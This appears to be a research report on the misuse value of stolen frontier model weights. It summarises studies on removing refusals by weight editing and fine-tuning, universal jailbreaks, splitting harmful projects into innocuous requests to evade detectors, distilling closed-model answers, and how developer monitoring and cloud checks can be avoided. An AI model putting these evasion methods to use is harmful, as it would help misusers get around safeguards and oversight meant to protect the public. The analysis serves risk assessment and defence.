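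TAR and SEAM, two of the better-known defences, assume that the attacker will train the model further. With TAR, the developer repeatedly simulates hostile fine-tuning and trains the model to keep refusing afterwards. SEAM arranges the weights so that training on harmful answers also damages the model's general ability.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, attacked protected models with 1 to 8 billion parameters without further training, chiefly by editing the models directly. They produced up to 96 edited variants of a model and counted a prompt as broken if any variant gave a harmful answer. By this measure, the attacks broke between 16% and 96% of harmful prompts, depending on the model, the defence and the test. On models protected by the SEAM defence, a single variant chosen at random broke only 4–5% of prompts.

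The result over many tries probably matters more for a thief, because trying extra variants takes little effort and no provider can close the thief's account after repeated failures. The thief can also choose promising variants in advance. On the 8-billion-parameter model with SEAM, ten variants chosen using other prompts broke 70% to 96%. The main difficulty is recognising a correct answer among many wrong ones, which is easy for computer code, because the thief can run it, and hard for instructions in virology.

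TAR held up better than SEAM. On one test of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, editing succeeded on 26% of prompts with TAR, 73% with SEAM and 85% with neither. TAR's exact figures are less reliable than its lead, because Kuo and colleagues report its result on another test as 33% in one table and 77% in another. Adding a defence against editing cut success rates by a further 10–20%. The existing defences also generally made the models worse at following harmless instructions, which companies selling access to their models would be reluctant to accept.

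### Taking the knowledge out before training

TAR and SEAM leave most of the dangerous knowledge in the model and try to stop people from reaching it. Filtering the pretraining text instead reduces how much of that knowledge the model learns. The most thorough published test of filtering is by O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with the full text and some with filtered versions. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did no better than chance on one form of the biology test, and the team saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

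The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats, more than in any comparable earlier experiment they found. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with defences added after training. One of those later defences, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal handling of a dangerous subject, and harmless training on Wikipedia text soon broke it. The same training did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models.

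The result is impressive compared with earlier defences, but the attack was small compared with what a determined thief might attempt. It took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost around $100 at the same assumed rental price. The 305 million tokens were about one part in 1,800 of the original training text. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with a budget about ten thousand times larger. A filtered model might resist that attacker too, but this experiment cannot show that. It also cannot show how well filtering works in a model hundreds of times larger, which might infer some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training text.

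Filtering also did not stop the models from making good use of a passage containing the answer when O'Brien and colleagues supplied one. Circuit breaking made that harder, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text. The team notes that if a search tool can find the passage, a person could find it too, so the model may not be adding much. This argument is fair for looking up a fact but less convincing for a frontier model, which would help an attacker partly by explaining the passage and working out why an experiment had failed.

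The amount of text the filter removes also seems to matter. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets, apparently without effect. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. They removed the refusals from both and found gpt-oss about as good at biology as one would expect from its general ability. Textbooks and papers repeat the same facts many times, so a model can probably still learn them from half the copies. O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching a model false biology to make the true facts harder to restore. This didn't help, and often raised the model's score on the dangerous material.

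The filtered models can still use text supplied to them, which could be an advantage for a closed model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could keep the dangerous knowledge in a separate database and open it only to trusted users. A vetted biologist would still get useful answers, but someone who stole only the weights would have a model that had never learned the material. The developer would have to protect the database as well, but could keep it on far fewer machines than the model. This would work better for facts than for skills such as finding flaws in software, which a model cannot look up.

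### From open models to a stolen closed one

Nearly all these experiments used open-weight models because outsiders can get hold of them. Closed frontier models are often larger and may have had more elaborate safety training, so the results may not carry over exactly. The best direct evidence that they broadly do is that OpenAI removed the refusals from o4-mini with the same further training it had used on gpt-oss. OpenAI had also given gpt-oss its latest safety training, so the model's protections were not outdated. Toh and Jain cite Zhan and colleagues, who stripped protections from a closed model through its developer's paid fine-tuning service, without holding the weights.

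Developers of closed models also have little reason to build in tamper resistance. It can make the model worse for paying customers, and it is useful only if somebody else gets the weights. Most developers would sensibly spend the money on preventing theft instead. A stolen closed model might therefore be easier to alter than an open-weight model whose developer expected people to try.

The main obstacle for the thief is engineering. The software that people use on open-weight models expects published file formats and familiar designs, and a stolen model may have neither. Large models are also harder to alter. Dombrowski and colleagues could not use their own toolkit to alter the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on eight powerful chips and had to write separate code for it. A thief who has taken the developer's code along with the weights would find the work much easier.

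Money is a smaller obstacle. If removing refusals from a frontier model cost a hundred times as much as it did for Llama 2-Chat 70B, the computing would still cost only $20,000. If an attempt damages the model, the thief can start again from an untouched copy of the file. Someone who can run the stolen model can probably also remove most of its refusals, though this may take weeks of work and somewhat reduce the model's quality.

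## What it takes to run a stolen frontier model

The third premise is that a thief can run the stolen model well enough to do harm with it. Developers don't publish the sizes of closed frontier models, so the best evidence comes from open-weight models with a trillion parameters or more. One of these costs about $40,000 a month to run on a rented server, and a compressed version runs on a single high-end desktop computer. Many small groups could afford that. They may find it harder to get an unfamiliar model working without its developer's software.

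### What a thief needs besides the weights

A model needs fast memory because the chips have to read weights for every token. Mistral Large 4, whose weights the French company Mistral released in October 2026, has about 1.05 trillion parameters, according to Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026). The model contains 128 specialised subnetworks, called experts, but uses only four of them, plus a shared one, at each step, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. So about 52 billion parameters are active for each token. At one byte per parameter, the chips have to read 52 gigabytes per token. An external drive that delivers one gigabyte a second would take 52 seconds to do this, while Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, reads its own memory at about 4,800 gigabytes a second. All the weights have to be in fast memory, even though most are idle at any moment, because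 the choice of experts changes from token to token.

The thief also needs software that performs the model's operations in the right order. The weights reveal the size of each layer but not every detail of what happens between layers. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and a new design that existing programs could not run. Unsloth's *Kimi K3*, a guide from a company that makes tools for running models, describes some of the extra work. Unsloth's engineers built on new code for the design, fixed a memory allowance that was too small for large batches, and converted the format that marks who is speaking in a conversation. Moonshot had also trained K3 to keep its earlier reasoning in the conversation. Software for many other models deletes that reasoning, so someone who didn't know this might get worse answers without knowing why.

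A thief also needs the model's tokenizer, the list that matches pieces of text to numbers. Without it, the model's output is just a string of numbers. The tokenizer is a small file that the thief would probably find near the weights. For hacking, the thief also needs agent tools, which run the commands the model writes, return the results and keep notes over a long task. Free versions exist, but a model may work less well with tools it wasn't trained with.

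Running a frontier model takes engineers, and the people who run open-weight models get help that a thief would not. In its launch post on the Kimi website, Moonshot said it was preparing for K3's release with companies that run models and with the maintainers of free software. AI models can replace some of this help, even if the thief didn't get the developer's code. Moonshot says an early version of K3 did most of the team's work optimising the low-level programs that run on the chips. A thief could get similar help from an ordinary online model, because such requests look like normal engineering.

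### The memory and the rent

At one byte per parameter, Mistral Large 4 takes up 1,050 gigabytes. A server with eight H200 chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, has 1,128 gigabytes in total, which leaves 78 gigabytes for working memory. The model stores intermediate results for every token in a conversation there to avoid recomputing them. ApX's *Mistral Large 3*, a hardware calculator for Mistral's previous large model, lists 352 kilobytes per token. If Large 4 needs about the same, 78 gigabytes would hold roughly 220,000 tokens, or about two ordinary novels, shared among everyone using the server.

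Even that is optimistic, because ApX counts only about 90% of a chip's memory as usable. That would leave 1,015 gigabytes across eight H200s, which is less than the weights alone take up. The one-byte version therefore probably needs more than eight H200s, or newer chips with more memory.

Storing each parameter in half a byte would reduce the weights to 525 gigabytes. Mistral's own version in this format takes up about 610 gigabytes, according to Spider's Web, probably because some parts keep a higher precision and the format needs extra scaling numbers. That version fits on eight H200s and, with ApX's 10% allowance, leaves about 405 gigabytes, enough for over a million tokens of working memory.

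EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put H200 rent at $6.88 an hour on 28 November. At that rate, eight cost $55 an hour, or about $39,600 for 30 days. Prices change quickly and vary by country. The H200 price had risen 14.7% in a week, and Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports a 160% rise since January. In China in October, eight-chip H200 servers rented for about 127,000 yuan a month each (roughly $18,000 at seven yuan to the dollar), according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H200 near-spot leased at 127,000, H100 five-year closed listing at 82,000*.

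A closed frontier model could be much larger than Large 4, but rent grows only in proportion to size. A model with 5 trillion parameters would need 2.5 terabytes at half a byte each. Three eight-chip servers could hold it and would rent for about $119,000 a month. Buying the hardware costs more upfront. Raymond (2026) estimates in *2.8兆パラメータAI「Kimi K3」公開 動かすには1億円超級サーバが必要？* that running Kimi K3 at a practical speed takes 12 to 16 H200s and 100 to 200 million yen, or about $0.7 to $1.3 million at 150 yen to the dollar.

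### What compression costs in quality

Compression rounds each weight to a coarser value, which can make the model worse. The loss can be small even at half a byte per weight if the developer plans for it. Moonshot stores most of K3's weights at that size, so the official 1.56-terabyte release is already the full-quality model.

Going further does cost quality. Unsloth measured how often its compressed versions of K3 had the same favourite next token as the full model. It also measured perplexity, which for a text of $N$ tokens is

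$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right).$$

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and lower is better.

| Size of Kimi K3 | Same favourite token as the full model | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1,560 GB | – | 1.46 |
| 861 GB | 90% | 1.74 |
| 711 GB | 84% | 2.13 |
| 594 GB | 79% | 2.58 |

Many of the disagreements are probably harmless, such as a choice between two synonyms. But the typical probability of the correct token falls from 69% in the full model to 39% in the smallest version, which is a large loss. A version's quality also depends on the skill of whoever makes it. Unsloth found that a rival's 619-gigabyte version had a perplexity of 54.56, which would make it close to useless. Unsloth was testing its own product, so the comparison deserves some caution.

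Exam scores suggest less damage. *Kimi K3 GGUF*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes a version of only 330 gigabytes. That version scored 79.5% on the MMLU exam, against 85% for the full model, and 92.5% against 96% on a mathematics competition, with no loss on a short programming test. The person who made the smaller version also ran the tests and had not yet published the method.

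Short exams may miss problems that appear in long tasks, as they may with the damage from removing refusals. Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4* page warns users of the half-byte version of that smaller model to "expect lower performance on long context." This would matter more for a hacking agent that has to use what it found 200 steps earlier than for someone asking a single chemistry question.

### How much computing each harm needs

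The amount of computing power a thief needs depends mostly on how many copies of the model have to run at once, and for how long. The figures below assume a model like Mistral Large 4 and 30 days of use.

| Use | Assumed scale | Computing cost | Who could pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert advice | One conversation at a time | $39,600 for a rented server | A small group or a wealthy individual |
| Hacking campaign | 100 agents working day and night | About $200,000 | Organised criminals, companies, governments |
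| Mass surveillance | Daily messages of 50 million people | About $2.4 million | Governments and very large companies |

Someone seeking advice on a weapon uses very little computing. At 15 tokens a second for eight hours a day, the model would produce 13 million tokens in a month. Mistral charges $2.10 per million output tokens, so a customer would pay about $27. The thief pays over a thousand times as much because the whole model must be kept in memory for one user, whereas Mistral spreads that cost over many customers.

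The thief could also avoid renting hardware by running the model on their own computer. Spider's Web reports that staff at Hugging Face ran Large 4 at about 15 tokens a second on a single Apple computer with 512 gigabytes of memory. They must have used a compressed version, since the official version, at half a byte per parameter, would not fit in that memory. Fifteen tokens a second is faster than most people read, but a model that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning first would take about 22 minutes to start answering, which someone planning an attack over several months could tolerate.

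A hacking campaign needs more hardware because many agents work at the same time. An agent that keeps 50,000 tokens in working memory uses 17.6 gigabytes at ApX's rate, so one H200 server has room for about 23 agents alongside the model stored at half a byte per parameter. A hundred agents need five servers. A thousand would need 44, which would cost about $1.7 million a month. A successful ransomware gang could afford the hundred-agent campaign. A group with less money could run 20 agents on one server, or run all hundred for a week.

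Banerjee lists mass surveillance among the possible uses of stolen weights. A government might want the model to read 2,000 tokens of messages a day from each of 50 million people and write 100 tokens about each person. At Mistral's prices, including $0.70 per million tokens read, this would cost $2.4 million a month. Most governments could pay that, so the main obstacle is getting the messages, which few organisations other than governments, phone companies and large online platforms can do. A government that has them could also use a cheap open-weight model for most of the reading. Stealing a frontier model would therefore add much less to surveillance than to hacking.

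### Rented servers as a point of control

Thieves without enough chips have to rent more, which gives cloud companies a chance to stop them. For a small order, a cloud company may ask for little more than an email address, a phone number and a working payment card. Large orders for scarce chips usually involve a contract, a credit check and a search of sanctions lists. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who train large models that could be used in cyberattacks. Running a finished model would not have triggered the reporting requirement, which was aimed at training.

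A cloud company can see who pays, which chips they use, how busy those chips are and how much data goes in and out. It normally does not inspect the contents of a customer's computer memory, because ordinary customers would object. To the cloud company, a stolen model answering questions looks much like a business running Mistral Large 4. The company could search for specific files if the developer told it what to look for, but the developer may not know about the theft, and a compressed or retrained copy no longer matches the original file. Identity checks and billing records may be more useful for investigating an attack than for preventing one.

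Brokers and foreign providers weaken the checks further. Shanghai Metals Market reports that one broker leased out 128 H200 servers as bare metal, so the customer controls the whole machine. Another 256 could be moved to data centres of the customer's choice. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 count of 30 countries with public cloud sites that offer AI chips. It argues that restrictions in one place push users towards providers with less oversight, which seems likely for someone who has already stolen a model.

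A thief who owns the chips avoids cloud checks. Export controls are meant to keep the best chips out of some countries, but Gomes describes a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At Raymond's prices, that would buy a couple of hundred eight-chip servers. Export controls may slow a country that wants to train frontier models, but they are unlikely to stop it from getting the few servers needed to run one. Cloud checks also don't affect someone with a powerful enough desktop computer. They matter most for a group that needs several servers and owns none, such as a criminal gang planning a large hacking campaign.

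### Whether the cost keeps small groups out

A common objection is that frontier models are too big for small groups to use. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that running and fine-tuning the largest models requires so much computing power and expertise that the risk is "concentrated among well-resourced actors." Mint's *Are open-weight AI models like Kimi available for anyone to use?* also points out that weights are of little use without the computing power to run them.

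Running a frontier model as a public service takes many chips. According to 爱范儿's *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026), Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 or more. Banerjee thinks that even a state like Russia could not compete with OpenAI on price if it sold access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale. But a group planning an attack needs only one working copy and can tolerate slow answers.

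Independent users quickly got the largest open-weight models of 2026 running. Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July. Raymond reported the next day that users had published compressed versions, and a screenshot in Unsloth's guide is dated 29 July. A later version ran at 12.5 tokens a second on three small desktop machines, according to *Kimi K3 GGUF*. Mistral released Large 4 on 29 October, and it was running on a single Apple computer within days.

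These users had advantages, though. Moonshot had worked with software maintainers in advance, and a few specialists did the difficult work and shared the results. Even so, iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here* found that one popular desktop program offered K3 only through the cloud, and another had no official version yet. A thief who wants to keep the theft secret can't ask strangers to fix bugs or test a compressed copy. A capable private team might need weeks to do what took the open-weight community days, and an amateur group might never manage it.

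The objection is therefore stronger as a claim about skill than about money. Tse and colleagues' framework includes a class of "skilled developers" who work with a single server, which is enough to run Large 4. They also note that less skilled people can use a model that a more capable team has already altered. A thief could make a stolen model available to such people by sharing a working copy or privately running it for them. A group with a private login would need neither chips nor engineers, but the thief would have to trust it to keep the secret.

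## What the weights add over evading an online service's safeguards

The fourth premise is that a stolen model gives its holder more than they could get in other ways. The most obvious other way is to open an account with the developer and evade the safeguards. A fair comparison therefore takes one person, one harmful project and one model. It measures how much likelier the project is to succeed if the person holds the weights, with the refusals removed, than if they use the public service:

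$$\Delta = P(\text{success} \mid \text{weights}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{service}).$$

Comparing a stolen model with a service that refuses would greatly overstate how much theft matters, because a determined misuser is unlikely to give up at the first refusal.

Holding the weights could raise the chance of successful misuse in four ways. Answers come more reliably because no filter blocks them, and they may be better because the user doesn't have to disguise the question. The holder can also train the model for a specific task, and can try as often as they like without anyone tracking failed attempts. But the thief has to pay for servers, and the stolen copy becomes outdated, while a customer of the online service gets each new version when it comes out.

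Training for a special task is probably the smallest gain at present. For example, OpenAI's extra hacking training for gpt-oss barely improved the model's hacking ability. The other three gains depend on how well the developer defends the service.

### How hard the services are to jailbreak

Staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) attack the safeguards of leading companies, with the companies' cooperation. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) contains the best public evidence that theft adds little. The testers had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, in every system they had tried. The forbidden answers they obtained this way were about as accurate as those a similarly capable model with no safeguards would have given. So for someone as skilled as AISI's testers, Δ was close to zero once they had found the jailbreak.

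Finding a jailbreak had become much harder, though. AISI compared two systems released six months apart, testing both on requests about biological misuse. An expert got past the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The second required a new jailbreak and took more than seven hours, about 40 times the effort. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did. Even so, an expert who could do this in about a working day would save very little time by breaking into a frontier developer first.

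Developers defend much less well against most other harmful requests. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by AISI's Xander Davies, puts the time needed to break safeguards at about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Between providers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. When AISI plotted models' scores on a science exam against their resistance to attack, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Resistance seems to depend on how much work the developer puts into the defences.

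In February 2026 AISI announced an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which could make the seven hours of expert work less of an obstacle. Its testers later broke the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, one jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied for the test, including in long tasks where the model acts over many turns, which make up most of a hacking campaign.

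*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes an outside test of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. The testers made hundreds of thousands of automated attempts to get the models to comply with 7,826 harmful requests, and had three other models vote on whether each apparent success was real. Most attempts failed against both models, but the testers thought the overall averages understated the remaining weaknesses.

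OpenAI's own figures show the clearest improvement. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures come from the company selling the model, and a set of known jailbreaks can't include ones invented later. OpenAI attributes the improvement to the model's own training, which a thief could undo. A customer also faces classifiers, stricter refusals for accounts that OpenAI considers risky, and monitoring across several conversations.

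Those outer layers can make a jailbreak look more successful than it is. After a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic examined the examples and said, according to SecurityWeek, that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. The service may have switched those requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic designed it to. Anthropic had reason to play the incident down, but a customer who gets an answer may not be getting it from the model they wanted, whereas a thief running stolen weights knows which model is answering.

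### Splitting a project into harmless-looking requests

A misuser can also avoid openly harmful requests by dividing a project into small questions that look innocent on their own, putting these to the safeguarded model, and using a weaker model that refuses nothing to combine the answers. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured how well this works in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They generated candidate multiple-choice questions and kept those that weak models got wrong, that safety-trained models refused, and that several strong models willing to answer gave the same answer to. About 1% of the candidates passed every filter, which left 50 questions in biology.

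| Model | Correct when asked directly | Correct with the best ordinary jailbreak | Correct with split requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Splitting the request helped most with GPT-5, which was the hardest of these models to jailbreak. This is good evidence that safeguards can be evaded, but it also suggests that having the weights would add a lot. Brown and colleagues kept only questions on which the strong models agreed, and treated the agreed answer as correct. A model of GPT-5's strength without refusals should therefore get nearly all of them right, against 50.6% for the person splitting requests. That score also overstates how many answers the person knew. If each question had four options, someone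 who knew a third of the answers and guessed the rest would score 50%.

Splitting also gave Brown and colleagues worse results than asking directly, on questions that the strong model would answer anyway. A thief can give the model the whole problem, including what has gone wrong so far, and doesn't need to know how to break the project into parts.

The misuser's main advantage is that split requests are hard to detect. A detector can be scored by how often it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. A standard filter scored 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks and 0.60 on split requests. Training it on examples of the attacks raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76. Brown and colleagues then had a larger model review the most suspicious requests from each user's whole history, which raised that model's score from 0.71 to 0.86. This worked less well when harmful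 requests made up a small share of an account's traffic, and it assumes the company can tell which requests come from the same person.

### Building a private substitute from harmless answers

Someone who wants a model on their own machine can use a closed model to improve an open one. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) took an open model whose refusals had already been removed, trained it on a frontier model's answers to harmless chemistry questions, and tested it on eight chemical-weapons tasks. This is a kind of distillation in which the copier never asks the closed model for dangerous material.

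They reported the share of the gap between the two models that the training closed:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{m(F) - m(W)}{m(S) - m(W)},$$

where $m$ is the score on the tasks, $W$ the open model before training, $F$ the same model afterwards and $S$ the frontier model without its safeguards. If the open model scored 2, the frontier model 4 and the trained model 3, the training would have closed half the gap. Someone with the frontier model's weights and no refusals gets 100% by definition.

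Training Llama 3.3 70B on harmless answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet closed 33.7% of the gap. Training it on answers about chemical weapons closed 50.9%, so the harmless answers were about two thirds as effective. Kaunismaa and colleagues add in slides for a 2026 conference that about a thousand examples were enough for a significant gain, far fewer than the 16,000 requests in two days that OpenAI noticed in the Moonshot case. Training on textbooks instead gave little or no benefit, which suggests that the frontier model's answers contributed something that wasn't easy to get from public text.

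Stricter filters did not solve the problem. Kaunismaa and colleagues also used a demonstration service guarded by Anthropic's classifiers, which refused 99.92% of their harmless questions about making ordinary chemicals. But they still got useful answers by asking about everyday subjects that involve some chemistry. The result was 49.0% of the gap, about the same as the 47.2% with answers from an unguarded model. A company could prevent this only by blocking a great deal of harmless chemistry.

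The substitute is still clearly worse than a stolen copy. Kaunismaa and colleagues found that training on answers from Claude 4 Opus closed 71.1% of the gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model almost a year older than Opus. The substitute would presumably have been further behind Opus itself. The method also transferred poorly between subjects. Training on biology answers closed 16.9% of the gap in chemical weapons, and training on inorganic chemistry answers closed 11.2%. The researchers did not test whether harmless biology answers help with biological weapons.

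Harmless answers closed a third of the gap in score, but they might have closed much less of the gap in practical success, because a single mistake can ruin a chemical procedure. The automated judge agreed with human chemical-weapons experts 88% of the time on which of two answers was better, but it lowered the score for only about half of the mistakes that the researchers had planted.

Paid fine-tuning is a more direct route to a customised model. Some developers let customers train a closed model on their own examples without giving them the weights, and the work by Zhan and colleagues mentioned earlier showed that this can remove refusals. Kaunismaa and colleagues cite two further papers on such attacks, by Halawi and colleagues in 2024 and Davies and colleagues in 2025. AISI lists fine-tuning services among the kinds of access that can create weaknesses that are hard to fix. Theft adds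 less where such a service exists for a dangerous model. But the developer can still inspect the training examples, filter the answers and delete the altered model, or not offer fine-tuning for its most dangerous models.

### How much a jailbreak damages the answers

A jailbroken model may answer and still be wrong, because the jailbreak has distorted the question or distracted the model. This is difficult to measure with real weapons questions, since few people can tell good instructions from bad ones. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got round the difficulty by making models refuse questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, and then jailbreaking them. They defined the tax as the share of the original accuracy that was lost, counting only questions that the jailbroken model answered:

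$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{jailbroken accuracy}}{\text{original accuracy}}.$$

Jailbreaks sometimes made the models much less accurate. Llama 3.1 70B normally got 93.9% of the school mathematics problems right. One jailbreak got it to answer again but cut its accuracy by 91%, to about 8%. Nikolić and colleagues also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, using mathematics problems reworded to sound criminal so that the model's own safety training made it refuse. Some jailbreaks got it to answer more than 99% of the time but reduced its accuracy by up to 26%.

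Other jailbreaks reduced the model's accuracy by almost nothing, and a jailbreak's success rate did not predict how much accuracy was lost. Larger models did not lose less, since most attacks caused similarly high losses on a version with 405 billion parameters. Nikolić and colleagues found that training a model to stop refusing preserved most of its accuracy. Someone who has stolen the weights can do this freely, though Dombrowski and colleagues found that it can reduce the model's quality somewhat.

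These losses seem to contradict AISI's finding that its jailbreaks gave nearly full accuracy, probably because AISI's experts were looking for jailbreaks that gave accurate answers, while Nikolić and colleagues compared eight representative methods, good and bad. An expert can choose a jailbreak that reduces accuracy only a little, but a novice who copies one from the internet may pick a bad one, and is also the least able to notice that the answers have got worse.

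Anthropic has drafted a scale for rating the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks. A jailbreak rates lower if it produces many answers but only some of them work, because the attacker then needs the expertise to tell which ones work. It rates higher if it works on many different tasks, partly because an attack in several steps needs help with every step.

### Twenty answers in a row

Small differences in reliability can matter a lot, as an invented example shows. Suppose a project needs 20 correct answers and fails if any is missing. If each answer comes with probability $p$, independently of the others, the project succeeds with probability $p^{20}$. If $p$ is 90% through the service and 99% with the weights, having the weights raises the project's chance of success from 12% to 82%.

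If the customer gets a second independent try whenever an answer fails, both tries fail only 1% of the time. The chance of success per step then rises from 90% to 99%, and the customer's overall chance matches the thief's 82%. The thief could also retry and reach 99.8%, but a third try would bring the customer to 98%. The service's protection therefore depends on noticing and limiting retries.

| What happens after a failed answer | Chance per step | Chance for the whole project |
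|---|---|---|
| The customer gets no second try | 90% | 12% |
| The company stops the customer after nine failures in ten | 90.9% | 15% |
| The company stops the customer after half of failures | 94.5% | 32% |
| The customer always gets one second try | 99% | 82% |

A company would struggle to notice retries at a success rate of 90%, because the whole project involves only about two failures, and plenty of honest customers have two requests blocked in a week. Better safeguards make a misuser easier to notice as well as less successful. As a rough illustration, suppose each try succeeded as often as jailbreaks got past the two OpenAI models. At 41%, the misuser would need about 49 tries to get 20 answers, with 29 failures. At 8.5%, they would need about 235 tries, with 215 failures, which even modest monitoring would catch.

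The example assumes that tries are independent. A universal jailbreak breaks that assumption in the misuser's favour, because once it works on one step it probably works on the others. The difficulty is then finding the jailbreak and finishing the project before the company blocks it. But some failures will repeat however often the misuser tries. If half of all failures were like this, a second try would raise the chance of finishing the project only to 34%.

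Retries also help only if the user can recognise a failure. A refusal is obvious, and code that doesn't run is nearly as obvious. A plausible mistake in a laboratory procedure may show up only after weeks of work, or never. Suppose a model answers correctly 99% of the time, but a jailbreak reduces its accuracy by 26%, the worst loss for Claude 3.5 Haiku. It would be right about 73% of the time, and a user who couldn't spot the errors would get all 20 answers right in only one project out of 500. For such a user, a copy that answers properly without a jailbreak would be far more useful than extra tries.

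### Where theft is worth most

Stolen weights add almost nothing for misuse that online services barely guard against. Someone who wants abusive messages or crude propaganda can usually get them from an online service within minutes, and has no good reason to spend $40,000 a month on servers instead.

Stolen weights add more to a large hacking project than to a small one. Writing a single attack program takes few requests, and the attacker can test each answer by running it, so a working jailbreak may be nearly as good as the weights. But a hundred agents working day and night for a month would send a huge number of requests to a company that is looking for such activity. One new classifier could stop them all, as an Anthropic classifier stopped a jailbreak of Fable 5 in July. Ordinary customers may also get a weaker model for this work, or none. OpenAI initially planned to give Astra's advanced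 cybersecurity abilities only to a small group of testers. Someone who stole the weights would have those abilities immediately and could use them for as long as the servers ran.

The best online services' safeguards are hardest to evade on questions about biological and chemical weapons, where users also have the most trouble recognising a wrong answer. A private copy of a stolen model would therefore help a novice much more than an expert in jailbreaks, who might need only a day to get similar answers online. However, an expert using an online service would still have to avoid detection for the months that a weapons project could take.

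So far this section has compared stealing a model's weights with jailbreaking the same model, but a misuser can also switch providers. If three companies offer equally capable models and one can be jailbroken in half an hour, a misuser has little reason to steal the weights of the other two, even if their safeguards are strong. Theft becomes more valuable when the stolen model is much more capable than its rivals, or when the rivals are just as well protected. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable systems can give society time to prepare before dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available. A theft would end that delay early for whoever got the copy. The better a company protects its service, the more a misuser stands to gain from stealing the weights, so companies that improve their classifiers also need to improve their security.

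## Detecting and attributing misuse on the thief's own machines

AI developers employ investigators who look for misuse across many requests and accounts. Someone who runs a stolen model privately avoids both the investigators and the filters. The public record suggests that investigators are bad at keeping determined people off a service but often find out what those people are doing. The loss of their warnings would therefore matter more than the loss of their bans. Other people could still trace many attacks, though usually later, and they could rarely tell which model the attacker had used.

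### How investigators follow misuse on a service

Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report published in September. It describes operations, ranging from Russian espionage to a network of fake dating apps, that the company says it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All except one distillation campaign used models less capable than Fable and Mythos.

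An investigation may start with a blocked request, an automated alert or a tip. Investigators then look for other accounts that share something with the suspicious one, such as an internet connection or instructions reused word for word. In one Chinese surveillance case, two of three linked operations used the same exit from a commercial VPN, which hides its users' locations. Linking accounts matters because most of a group's activity may look harmless. A Russian group that built software for attack drones had nine accounts, eight of which were used only for ordinary freelance work.

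Once investigators understand an operation, the company can ban all the linked accounts at once and warn people outside the company. Anthropic contacted victims of the extortion group ShinyHunters, and it told other AI companies when a group was using their models too. Its engineers also use the findings to improve the filters, and they recently added classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development.

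The National (2026) reported Anthropic's statement that it had disrupted every operation in the report. But "disrupted" covers very different outcomes.

### What bans achieved in three cases

In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have enhanced the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus, which can cause severe pain for months. Such work can help with vaccines, but this project was to take place at a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated further.

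The investigators found that such requests normally went through a platform serving dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. The countries doing the research were in regions Anthropic does not serve, so the platform routed its traffic through the United States. It also used a zero-data-retention service, under which the provider does not store conversations. But its developers did their own programming through accounts without that protection, and much of what Anthropic learned probably came from those accounts.

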